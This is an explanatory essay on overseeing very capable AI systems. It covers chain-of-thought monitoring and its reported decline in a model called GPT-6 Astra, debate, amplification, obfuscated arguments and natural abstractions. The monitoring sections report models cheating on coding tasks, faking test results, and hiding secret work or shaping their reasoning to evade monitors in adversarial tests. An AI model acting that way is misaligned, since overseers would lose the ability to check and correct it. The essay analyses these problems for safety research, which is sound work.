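Rewarding outcomes does nothing to keep a model's reasoning in ordinary English, even when the text itself isn't penalised. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for signs of drift in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises the findings. Astra's reasoning is more compressed than that of its two predecessors and contains more phrases with no clear meaning, though people can still generally understand it. AISI expects that context would explain some of the odd phrases but not all, and it has preliminary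 evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible later in a long task.

The phrases that context can explain are jargon, like the agents' nicknames in the Hugging Face incident. Nobody has shown whether any of the other phrases stand for ideas that people don't have.

### What OpenAI found about GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra did a task and a monitor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about what Astra had done. Some questions were about whether a hint or other change had affected Astra's answer, some about the steps Astra took, and some about its output, such as whether it had cheated on a coding problem. The monitor saw only Astra's chain of thought, only its actions and final outputs, or everything.

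Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often leave out evidence monitors need and are sometimes empty. The gap narrows when the chains are longer, but in two of the tests Astra remained harder to monitor. Added information shifted its answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, much as in the thyroid experiment. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, while those that saw everything generally did worse.

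Other tests measured abilities that could make monitoring less reliable:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction about its own reasoning, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys such an instruction (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it can solve half the time without a chain of thought (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

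The instructions in the first two rows were, for example, to use only lower-case letters or to avoid certain words. An older model, GPT-5.5, followed such instructions 1.7% of the time in OpenAI's test. Astra could work through a physics problem in alternating capital and small letters and get the right answer. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it for other purposes.

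The last row matters more for the serial argument, because it measures how much the model can do before it has to write out its reasoning. AISI warns that Astra might have seen the problems, or similar ones, in training, which could have inflated the result.

Astra could sometimes hide its reasoning from a monitor in tests that pushed it to do so, but OpenAI found no sign that it could do this when a task required it to write out its reasoning. The company told Astra to work secretly on maths problems during a programming job. The problems took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and a monitor that could see everything noticed the secret work every time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the worrying findings come largely from adversarial tests like these, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

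### Reasoning in activations

A developer could reduce a network's need to write out its reasoning by letting it feed its activations back into itself. This is attractive because activations can carry far more information than words. Each token Llama 3.1 8B writes is one of about 128,000 possibilities, which amounts to 17 bits. One of its activations is a list of 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at the usual precision. The network can't use all those bits, but the difference is still very large.

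How much this matters for oversight depends on whether people can read what the network passes along. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that revises a whole block of text over repeated passes. The upper limit on the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable ordinary model if nobody can interpret what goes from one pass to the next, and 1.1 times if people can.

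Shortly before Astra's system card came out, the news site The Information reported that Astra used "recurrent depth", a technique in which a model processes the same text several times before it writes. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects the reactions. Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, thought the technique might be the worst development for AI safety so far, mainly because a developer could scale it up until models hardly reasoned in words. Alex Mallen expected such models to learn to use concepts that people fundamentally don't understand.

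Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some of the critics were relieved. If he is right, Astra still has to write down its longer reasoning, and the fear is about future models from OpenAI or its competitors.

### Why reliance on monitoring is declining

In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. He also says that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing", and gives three causes:

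- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

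The Astra results fit the second and third causes well. OpenAI reports that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. It also reports that this control correlates with Astra's ability to work without a chain of thought. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the written reasoning, and quite confident that architecture doesn't explain the change.

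*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* doubts that greater capability explains the whole decline in monitorability. It argues that the decline is too large to fit the trend, that nobody seems to have predicted it, and that recurrent depth or accidental training pressure on the written reasoning may have contributed more than OpenAI thinks. It also points out that OpenAI's explanation is the more alarming one, because a training mistake can be fixed, but if monitorability falls simply because models get smarter, it will presumably keep falling.

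Pachocki is more hopeful. He thinks OpenAI may be able to make chains of thought more monitorable once it better understands how different training objectives and ways of using computing power at run time affect one another. He also wants to train monitors that have direct access to the network, so that they can read its activations as well as its text. He reports no results for either plan. He expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how far people can trust their monitoring.

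### Whether unfaithful reasoning is still useful

Emmons and colleagues argue that catching a model while it is misbehaving depends on monitorability, not faithfulness. Bürger and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can't reflect every detail of the computation, since it would then be a transcript of the whole network. They ask only that it mention the main influences.

A monitor can learn a lot from written reasoning even when it is incomplete or partly invented. The Hugging Face investigators found out a great deal about the attack from the agents' chains of thought without having to check each one against the agents' activations, and Greenblatt says that they relied heavily on this text.

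A second experiment by Li and colleagues supports this view less strongly than it first appears to. They added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions. A monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that had not, although seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. But a simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing to the monitor's success.

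The argument is stronger for detecting bad behavior than for correcting it. In the example of the model that faked its test results, the written reasoning was enough to catch the cheating. But an engineer who believed the stated reason would extend the deadline, and the model would go on cheating.

### What carries over to a superintelligence

The serial argument does not depend on how clever the system is. If a superintelligence is a transformer of limited depth, some problems will be too long for it to solve without writing out its reasoning, but it is uncertain which ones. AISI's figures for this limit differ by a factor of about nine between Sol and Astra. Two more increases of that size would raise the limit from half an hour to about 38 hours of human work, enough for a good deal of planning. This extrapolates from a single jump that may be partly an artefact, so it illustrates the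 danger and is not a forecast.

A system may also need to write down its intermediate steps but not its purpose. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* makes this objection to OpenAI's suggestion that the risk may be largely confined to tasks a model can do without a chain of thought. For example, the stress calculations for a sound power station could look much like those for one with a deliberate weakness. The calculations would still be useful, because an engineer who redid them might find the weakness regardless of the system's motive.

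The readability of the English is less secure than the serial limit because it depends on training choices. The limit also depends on developers' choices, since they could adopt architectures that reason in activations. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, OpenAI researcher Korbak (2025) recommends that companies measure monitorability and use the results in training and deployment decisions. OpenAI says it won't accept further losses of monitorability beyond some threshold without new ways to show that alignment generalises, but it hasn't said where that threshold is.

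If developers kept superintelligent systems writing at length, the monitors in OpenAI's tests would probably have more evidence to use, but people would have even more to read. Faithful text would also contain whatever concepts the system used. If a model's written reasoning faithfully included the quantity on page 40,212, the engineers would still have to work out what that quantity meant.

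## Whether hard reasoning can be split into steps a human can judge

Even if the million pages faithfully recorded the superintelligence's reasoning, no engineer would have time to judge them all. The usual reply is that no one person has to, because a large argument may split into parts that people can judge one at a time, and AI systems could do most of the splitting. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the simplest version, "factored cognition", in which a human divides a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time.

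Adding up a billion numbers splits easily into steps a human can judge, but the reasoning behind a new kind of power station might not. Amplification and debate, two proposals for supervising very capable systems, depend on whether such reasoning can be split this way.

### Amplification and HCH

Suppose an engineer can't work out whether the station would survive a strong earthquake. Under amplification, she asks an AI assistant smaller questions: how hard the ground would shake, which parts of the building would carry the load, and how much load each part can take. She combines the replies into an answer to her original question, and developers train the assistant to give that answer directly. In the next round she can ask the improved assistant harder subquestions, which lets her answer harder questions overall. Because her time is expensive, developers also train models to imitate how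 she chooses subquestions and combines the replies, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei explain in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

Amplification tries to approximate an imaginary process called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". The name refers to itself because the process is recursive. A person answering a question may consult copies of the whole process, and the person in each copy may do the same. If each person asks ten subquestions and the process stops six levels below the first person, 1,111,111 people take part. At an hour each, they would do more than 500 years of work, and each would see at most one question and ten answers.

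HCH is a thought experiment about what a very large team could work out if no member understood the whole problem, and nobody plans to run it with real people. The team would also have its members' faults. If all the engineers shared a mistaken belief about steel, a million copies of them would share it too.

### How a debate works

In a debate, two AI systems compete to convince a human judge. Both see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, but they say only experiments can settle whether that holds in a given setting.

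Suppose the case for the power station forms a tree. The conclusion rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. At the bottom are one million pages, each with a calculation that an engineer can redo in ten minutes. Redoing them all would take one engineer about 83 years of full-time work. In a debate, one system defends the station, and its opponent has to say which of the ten top claims is false. The defender gives the ten claims supporting it, and the opponent chooses again. After six choices they are arguing about one page, and the engineer redoes that page's calculation.

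One path of six steps is evidence about the other 999,999 pages only because a capable opponent chose it, and that opponent had every incentive to lead the engineer to a bad page if there was one. Similarly, a novice can't tell whether a professional's opening move in Go is good, but can watch two professionals finish the game and see who has the higher score.

Irving and colleagues also show how debate could check a count of prime numbers. There are 172 primes up to 1,024. If Alice claims 173, Bob asks her how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 173, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one and asks the same question about that half. After ten halvings one number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A range of about a trillion numbers would take 40 halvings.

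### What the complexity result shows

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources it takes to solve them, makes this more precise. A judge working alone, in an amount of time that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, can answer the questions in a class called P. If an adviser may hand the judge a solution to check, the class is NP. In a debate, the first debater wins if there is an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement x₂, and so on, until the judge H accepts:

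∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, such debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include playing perfectly in a version of Go that limits the number of moves, and running a deterministic simulation for an exponential number of steps.

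The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, which may take unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Their method for simulations also fails when chance is involved, because a dishonest debater could choose random events that are each plausible but together lead to an extremely unlikely result.

Debate might even work when the judge doesn't understand some of the concepts involved. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen, which the debaters narrow down to a single inference. The inference is that the free functor is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and both forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. Someone who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows.

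Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and they should be, because the judge has only the lowest of the four grades of understanding, and only for one line. The method also requires that people can handle the concept by fixed rules. Experts often use concepts that nobody has formalised, and Irving and colleagues say that debating these is challenging.

### Ascription universality

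Is there reasoning that works but that no team of humans could carry out, however large? Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* tries to turn this question into a definition. Roughly, a question-answering system A is ascription universal if, for any computation C, a version of A with only slightly more resources than C is better informed than C. A could be HCH or a debate, and C could be training a neural network and then using it.

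We can find out what A believes by asking it, but a computation like C may not answer questions, so we have to ascribe beliefs to it. If a chess program plays as though it wants to win, we can work out which beliefs would make its moves sensible, perhaps that a pawn is worth being three moves ahead in development. If a program outputs 1 when given 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number were composite, we can say that it knows the number is prime. Christiano requires A to match every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C. A way of ascribing beliefs is reasonable, roughly, if it does not itself do the hard reasoning that it credits to C.

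The definition then needs a test of who is better informed. Let 𝔼¹ stand for A's expectations, 𝔼² for those ascribed to C, and 𝔼 for our own. A dominates C, from our point of view, if for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs:

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

If A dominates C, then whatever we learn about the two sets of beliefs, our best estimate of X is our best guess at A's estimate of X. For example, let X be the number of years the power station will run before it needs major repairs. Suppose we learn that A expects 40 years and that C's behaviour implies 15. If A dominates C, we should expect 40. If learning about C would lower our estimate to 35, then C has some information that A lacks.

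Dominance is relative to the observer, so two people can disagree about whether a system is universal. Dominance means that we don't expect C to trick A, given what we know, but it doesn't guarantee that C never will.

### Reasoning that may be hard to match

Christiano tests the idea on computations that search through many programs, keep one that predicted past data well, and use it to answer new questions. In each case he asks whether HCH could learn everything the program had learned.

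When the program works by deduction, it starts from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying" and draws short chains of conclusions. HCH can follow the same chains, see that they would explain the past data, and infer by Bayes' theorem that the rules are probably true. It can then reach every conclusion the program reaches.

Modelling is harder. If the program simulates a room with Alice and Bob in it atom by atom, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but nothing in it is labelled "Alice". HCH would have to search for a bridging hypothesis, an account of how facts about atoms correspond to facts about people. Christiano hopes this search is not much harder than the one that found the simulation.

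His example of alien reasoning is an invented program that predicts whether the stock market will rise. It fills in a large table of numbers to maximise a quantity called the log determinant, subject to certain constraints, and takes its forecast from one entry. The other entries correspond to facts about the world, but the program doesn't show which ones. There is an argument for why this method should work, but it might be much harder to find than the method itself and take much longer to state. Other good methods may have no clean argument behind them.

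HCH would therefore have to learn to trust the method because it succeeds. It would also have to work out what the other entries mean by looking for the interpretation that best explains both the constraints and the good forecasts. Christiano thinks a sufficiently sophisticated Bayesian reasoner could probably do this, but calls the discussion "pretty speculative".

Christiano's last case is a system that improves its own reasoning. Suppose a process f designs a new process g, which has no track record. We would trust g only because we trust f, and f had reasons to expect g to work. If A already dominates f, A knows those reasons and can use them to understand g. Christiano is tentatively optimistic about this case and much more worried about opaque programs that "just work". The case is relevant to the learning version of the time argument, in which each generation's concepts build on the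 last. If he is right, an overseer that understood one generation would have a head start in understanding the next, though that overseer would be a vast organised process rather than an engineer with a textbook.

All this concerns idealised systems. Christiano also lists practical ones, such as a debate in which the debaters train jointly with the network they discuss, or HCH with tools for examining the network's internals. He thinks none of them is plausibly universal without additional mechanisms.

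### Flaws that nobody can find

In the power-station debate, the opponent knew which page was bad, but debaters can't always tell where an argument fails. Barnes and Christiano tried debate with human debaters and judges on physics problems. They report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

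Suppose the station is unsafe and a dishonest debater has to argue that it is safe. In their recipe, he picks a statement A that nobody can quickly settle and that seems about 50% likely to be true. He then claims that A is true and that if A is true, the station is safe. In logic, an "if" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one of his two claims is false, and his opponent has to settle A to find out which. The debater then splits each claim in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds he has 1,024 steps, only one of which is false.

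If one step in an argument of about 1,000 steps is flawed, a judge who checks a single step at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw. For a 95% chance, the judge would have to check about 95% of the steps. The opponent can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones and found none. Honest arguments about the same physics problems were also long and fragile. Two of them reached about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument tree written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, which is probably too much to expect.

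This problem is closely related to the problem of unfamiliar concepts. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer because of concepts she learned through long experience. To convince a layperson, she must argue without those concepts, so her argument becomes much longer, and she may no longer be able to tell at a glance where it goes wrong. Removing the phrase "fundamental group" from the drumskin proof had the same effect on a small scale. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that the version of a computation that humans can judge may be too long even for the AI to write out.

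Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only what the debaters could use that power to verify. The class of problems debate can settle then shrinks from PSPACE to MA, where the judge needs a complete written proof of moderate length and may use random choices to check it. Amplification has the same weakness. A question may break into subquestions the assistant can't answer, and someone may have to unpack the whole tree of subquestions to tell a bad breakdown from a good one.

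### Prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid obfuscated arguments is to make the debaters write everything down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives such a protocol, in which the honest side can win with limited computation. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues point out a drawback, which is that a debater has to supply the full argument in a form that humans can judge. They propose a different protocol in which the debate still follows only a short path through the argument.

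One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives a probability for each subclaim and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and a human judges the last subclaim reached. If the prover was right about the direction, it gains points in proportion to the estimator's error. Otherwise, it loses points in the same proportion.

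In the argument with one false step in 1,000, the estimator can give each step a 99.9% probability of being true. If the prover picks a step at random and challenges the estimate as too low, it gains 0.001 points in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 points in the other. Its average gain is zero, so the estimator can defend itself against this challenge without knowing which step is false.

The same tactic also works against an honest prover whose argument needs all 1,000 steps. The estimator can call the true conclusion false while being off by only 0.1% on each step, so the prover can win almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be ρ-stable, which means that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong.

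They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all studies would have to be flawed, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 1,000 steps that all have to hold, ρ is 1,000.

The protocol has two guarantees:

- An honest prover can win if its argument is stable and it can correctly answer every subclaim.
- A dishonest prover can't profit on average, even from an unstable argument, against an estimator with somewhat more computing power.

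The second guarantee also requires the estimator to have all the knowledge the prover has. Developers would try to meet this condition by using similar models for both roles. The guarantee fails if the prover is much stronger than the estimator, as a superintelligence would be compared with any model people already trusted. Both guarantees apply to average rewards, so the verdict in any single debate could still be wrong.

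For a tree with six levels and ρ at 4, developers would need on the order of 4⁶, or about 4,000, debates to get a useful training signal, compared with a million if they probed the ten-branch tree at random. But the proven limit on the estimator's work grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per step, so ten subclaims alone contribute a factor of about a billion. The protocol therefore suits trees with few branches.

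Most of the dispute is about how many important arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the first version, that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but they leave open how often that is so. In the discussion below the summary, Barnes praises the technical work but says it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and Irving agrees. Barnes also says the protocol doesn't solve her original physics examples. Mathematical proofs are also unstable in this sense, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having machines check them.

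In July 2026, a corrected version of the paper fixed an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability. In *When Debate Fails*, published a month earlier, Guan and Hou (2026) reported what they describe as the first full attempt to train models with the protocol. They trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on questions about long reading passages, with larger models standing in for the human judge. The training failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play.

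Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain this, because ordinary training may never reach an equilibrium that exists in theory. That worry is reasonable, but their result is weak evidence about what frontier models would do, because they worked from the uncorrected theory and a model with a billion parameters may be too weak to split up a claim sensibly.

### Experiments with weaker judges

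The first debate experiment did not use language. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier, the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one for 88.9% of the images. The debaters saw more of each image than the judge did, and this advantage represented greater intelligence.

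Later experiments have used language models and people. Many compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model or person argues for an answer and the judge questions them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three of these experiments. Judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. This matters because most people who consult an AI today hear from only one.

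The benefit of debate seems to depend on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges corrected themselves, and the less confident ones benefited more. The results for AI judges were mixed. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

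*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together instead of each arguing to win. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest AI judges by 6.3% on average but hurt two stronger tiers of judge by 3.7% and 2.8%. The proposed explanation is that a weak judge can check an agreed chain of steps but can't follow an argument between two sophisticated opponents. If so, the finding counts against debate, which is meant to help judges far weaker than the debaters. The finding comes from a single pair of models, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.

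*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study of four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system.

These experiments provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Irving thinks most follow-up studies have been too underpowered to detect the problem. Barnes would prefer fewer, deeper debates with well-trained human judges, and would test whether the judges almost always reach the right answer. A gain of five or six percentage points would not be enough to justify relying on debate for a decision like building a power station.

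### How much an overseer has to understand

The most demanding aim is for people to understand every answer they rely on. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman describes the hope that each answer leads back to a situation in which a human fully understood why it was correct.

Barnes and Christiano have a weaker requirement. If a model recommends a plan because it predicts certain consequences, it should report those consequences. The overseer needs the facts the model knows, but not every detail of how it computes. For example, a standard statistical procedure can fit a line to a station's temperature records using coefficients nobody would have guessed, but the procedure probably contains no hidden knowledge for an engineer to miss.

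Even if an overseer only wanted to rule out harmful intent, it would need much of the superintelligence's technical knowledge, at least where that knowledge bears on how a design could fail. In the discussion of *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano considers a computation that designs a computer with a back door for attackers. The overseer needs to know that the back door is there and would work, which is a fact about computers, not about motives. It doesn't need to know how the computation found the design.

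An easier way to be safe is to refuse whatever the overseer can't verify. Prover-estimator debate does this with unstable arguments, including true ones. The firm would then turn down a good power station if the only available argument for it had 1,000 fragile steps. It would avoid the danger but lose much of the benefit it wanted from a superintelligence, and a less careful competitor might build the station anyway.

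Barnes also points out that even a better protocol would miss anything a model knows but has no argument for that humans can understand. Getting a model to report such knowledge is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

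## Whether advanced systems would use human concepts

How much of a model's knowledge can't be explained to people depends partly on the concepts it uses. If a superintelligence shares most of its concepts with physicists and engineers, the firm can hope to find a familiar idea behind the quantity on page 40,212. Otherwise, even an honest explanation may be hard to follow. The best-known argument for expecting familiar concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed.

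### Three claims in one hypothesis

As AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, explains it, the hypothesis combines three claims:

1. The world permits compact summaries. Describing a wheel atom by atom would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but a handful, such as its shape and speed of rotation, are enough to predict how it affects things at a distance.
2. Many kinds of mind find the same summaries, because these are the most efficient way to keep the information that matters.
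3. The concepts people ordinarily use are approximately among these summaries.

Even if the world can be summarized compactly, minds with different purposes might each keep different summaries. Someone throwing a rock needs to know its weight and hardness, while a geologist needs its chemical composition. AISafety.info argues that a capable mind ends up needing most of these summaries. Someone who cared only about building great cars, for instance, might still have to learn how materials change under high pressure.

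The second claim could also be true without the third. In 1800 nobody had the concept of entropy, and many physicists thought of heat as a fluid called caloric. Perhaps every advanced civilisation ends up using entropy rather than caloric. Minds would then converge, but people in 1800 would have been using the wrong concept.

Even if all three claims are true, people might not be able to follow a superintelligence. The claims imply that human concepts are natural, but there may be other natural concepts that humans don't have. AISafety.info says the hypothesis implies that a very powerful AI would think in concepts humans can understand, but this requires a fourth claim, that people can learn the natural concepts they lack.

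Wentworth largely accepts the fourth claim. People who have never seen snow recognise it as a distinct kind of thing as soon as they see it, and he expects an AI's unfamiliar concepts to be similarly usable. He makes an exception for AIs with enough hardware to handle abstractions that can't fit in a human brain, which would be one kind of xeno-representation.

A commenter on *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's annual research update, gives a possible small example. Methanol freezes at −98°C, and a simulation of its molecules can reproduce this figure. But explaining why it isn't −96°C would involve so many interacting influences that nobody tries. Another commenter thinks ordinary chemical rules of thumb might explain why it isn't −108°C, so the limit on what we can explain may depend on how much precision we want.

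### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes part of the hypothesis precise. A latent is a quantity that an agent infers but doesn't observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. The paper examines when one agent can be sure that its latent can be worked out from whatever latent another agent uses.

Take a coin of unknown bias and flip it 1,000 times. Call the first 500 flips X₁, the second 500 X₂ and the bias Λ. The bias is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that once someone knows Λ, one half of the flips gives no further information about the other:

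P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy, which means that either half is enough to reveal Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Here H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, and ε is a small permitted error. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, each half will contain about 300 heads, and 19 times out of 20 it will give an estimate between about 56% and 64%. So either half reveals the bias if we round it coarsely. Someone who doesn't know the bias and sees 300 heads in the first half has good reason to expect about 300 in the second, but once they know that the bias is 60%, they learn nothing more about the second half from the first.

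Most other facts about the flips fail one of the conditions. The result of flip 37 isn't redundant, because nobody can recover it from the second half of the flips. Whether the coin favours heads is nearly redundant, but it doesn't mediate. Someone who knew only that the coin favours heads could still improve their forecast of the second half by counting heads in the first half.

Now suppose an engineer uses a latent Λ_E and a superintelligence uses Λ_S. If Λ_E is redundant to within ε_red and Λ_S mediates to within ε_med, then

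H(Λ_E | Λ_S) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Anyone who knew the superintelligence's latent would be almost certain of the engineer's, because anything that can be learned from each half alone is information the halves share, and the superintelligence's latent accounts for all of it.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If the engineer wants this guarantee whatever latent the superintelligence uses, her own latent must be natural. The superintelligence might, for example, remember the first 500 flips. That record mediates between the halves, because someone who has it can learn nothing more from the first half. The guarantee then requires that the engineer's latent can be worked out from the first half alone. By the same argument, it must also be possible to work it out from the second half alone, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

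The paper calculates the error for a coin flipped in two batches of 1,000, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Carol notes which face came up more often in the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about her note, mostly because the coin might be close to fair. The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the note.

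### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee lets people recover the engineer's concept from the superintelligence's, but to understand page 40,212 they need to recover the superintelligence's concept from the engineer's. They can do that only if the superintelligence's latent is natural too, in which case each latent determines the other. For example, if the superintelligence's latent for the coin also included the exact distribution of metal inside, the engineer couldn't work out that distribution from the coin's bias.

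The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the two sets of observations. People and a superintelligence might agree about coins, but we expect a superintelligence to predict many things better than people do. If the quantity on page 40,212 is there because it improves a prediction, the theorem may not apply to it.

Even where the theorem applies, it covers only what information is available, not how much computation it takes to extract it. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but nobody knows a practical way to find them when each has hundreds of digits. A translation between two sets of concepts could exist but be just as hard to compute.

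The strongest physical example of a natural latent comes from a gas. *The Plan* explains that each collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help predict what the gas will do. A superintelligence would face the same limit, because it couldn't measure the starting conditions perfectly either.

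How far this extends is less clear. Natural latents don't exist for every system, and they don't determine which laws connect the high-level quantities or how a mind should represent them. A commenter on *The Plan* objects that concepts such as love and humour depend on a mind's architecture. If so, physics gives little reason to expect an AI to share them.

### Interpretability as models improve

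Experience with neural networks gives another reason for optimism. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger writes that Olah, a pioneer of interpretability (the study of what happens inside networks), expected the work to get both easier and harder as models improved.

Simple models are easy to interpret. In a linear regression, each coefficient gives the effect of one input. Larger models are harder to interpret, and Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. One neuron in an image model, for example, responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Concepts become clearer with more capacity, and Olah had found the image model InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue until models reached roughly human level. After that, he thought, their concepts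 would still be clear but increasingly alien, so the models would become harder to interpret again.

Hubinger suspects that the curve falls at the end only because it assumes a human overseer. An overseer with AI help, as in amplification, might continue to understand models as they become more capable. But the engineer at the top of such a process might not understand the concepts herself.

The comparison of two image models supports only the middle of the curve. Critics also object that the curve puts all concepts on one line from worse to better, with human concepts partway along. Concepts can differ in many ways at once, so a system could improve from below human level to above it without ever using human concepts.

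If all minds developed concepts along the same path, a weak model should make roughly the mistakes that a small child makes. Image classifiers make some mistakes that people might make, such as taking a dark, shiny stone for a sea lion, but many of their errors look odd to us. Some classifiers rely heavily on texture where people rely on shape. Defenders of natural abstraction reply that these models see only still photographs and have a narrow task, which they can do well enough with bad concepts. They add that trees are a recurring pattern on Earth that any attentive observer would notice. This argument is persuasive for trees but less so for a concept like betrayal, which depends on how people think, although an AI that had to deal with people would have good reason to learn it.

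### Whether separately trained models agree

If learning about the same world leads minds towards the same concepts, separately trained networks should come to represent things in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that they do, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They compared models trained on images with models trained on text and reported that their representations became more similar as the models became more capable.

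*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the comparison with 1,024 images and their matching texts. The numbers in two networks' activations have no common meaning, so researchers compare how similar the items are to each other within each network. Global measures compare the pattern of similarities among all the items. A local measure, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the ten items closest to each item in each network and counts how many the two networks share.

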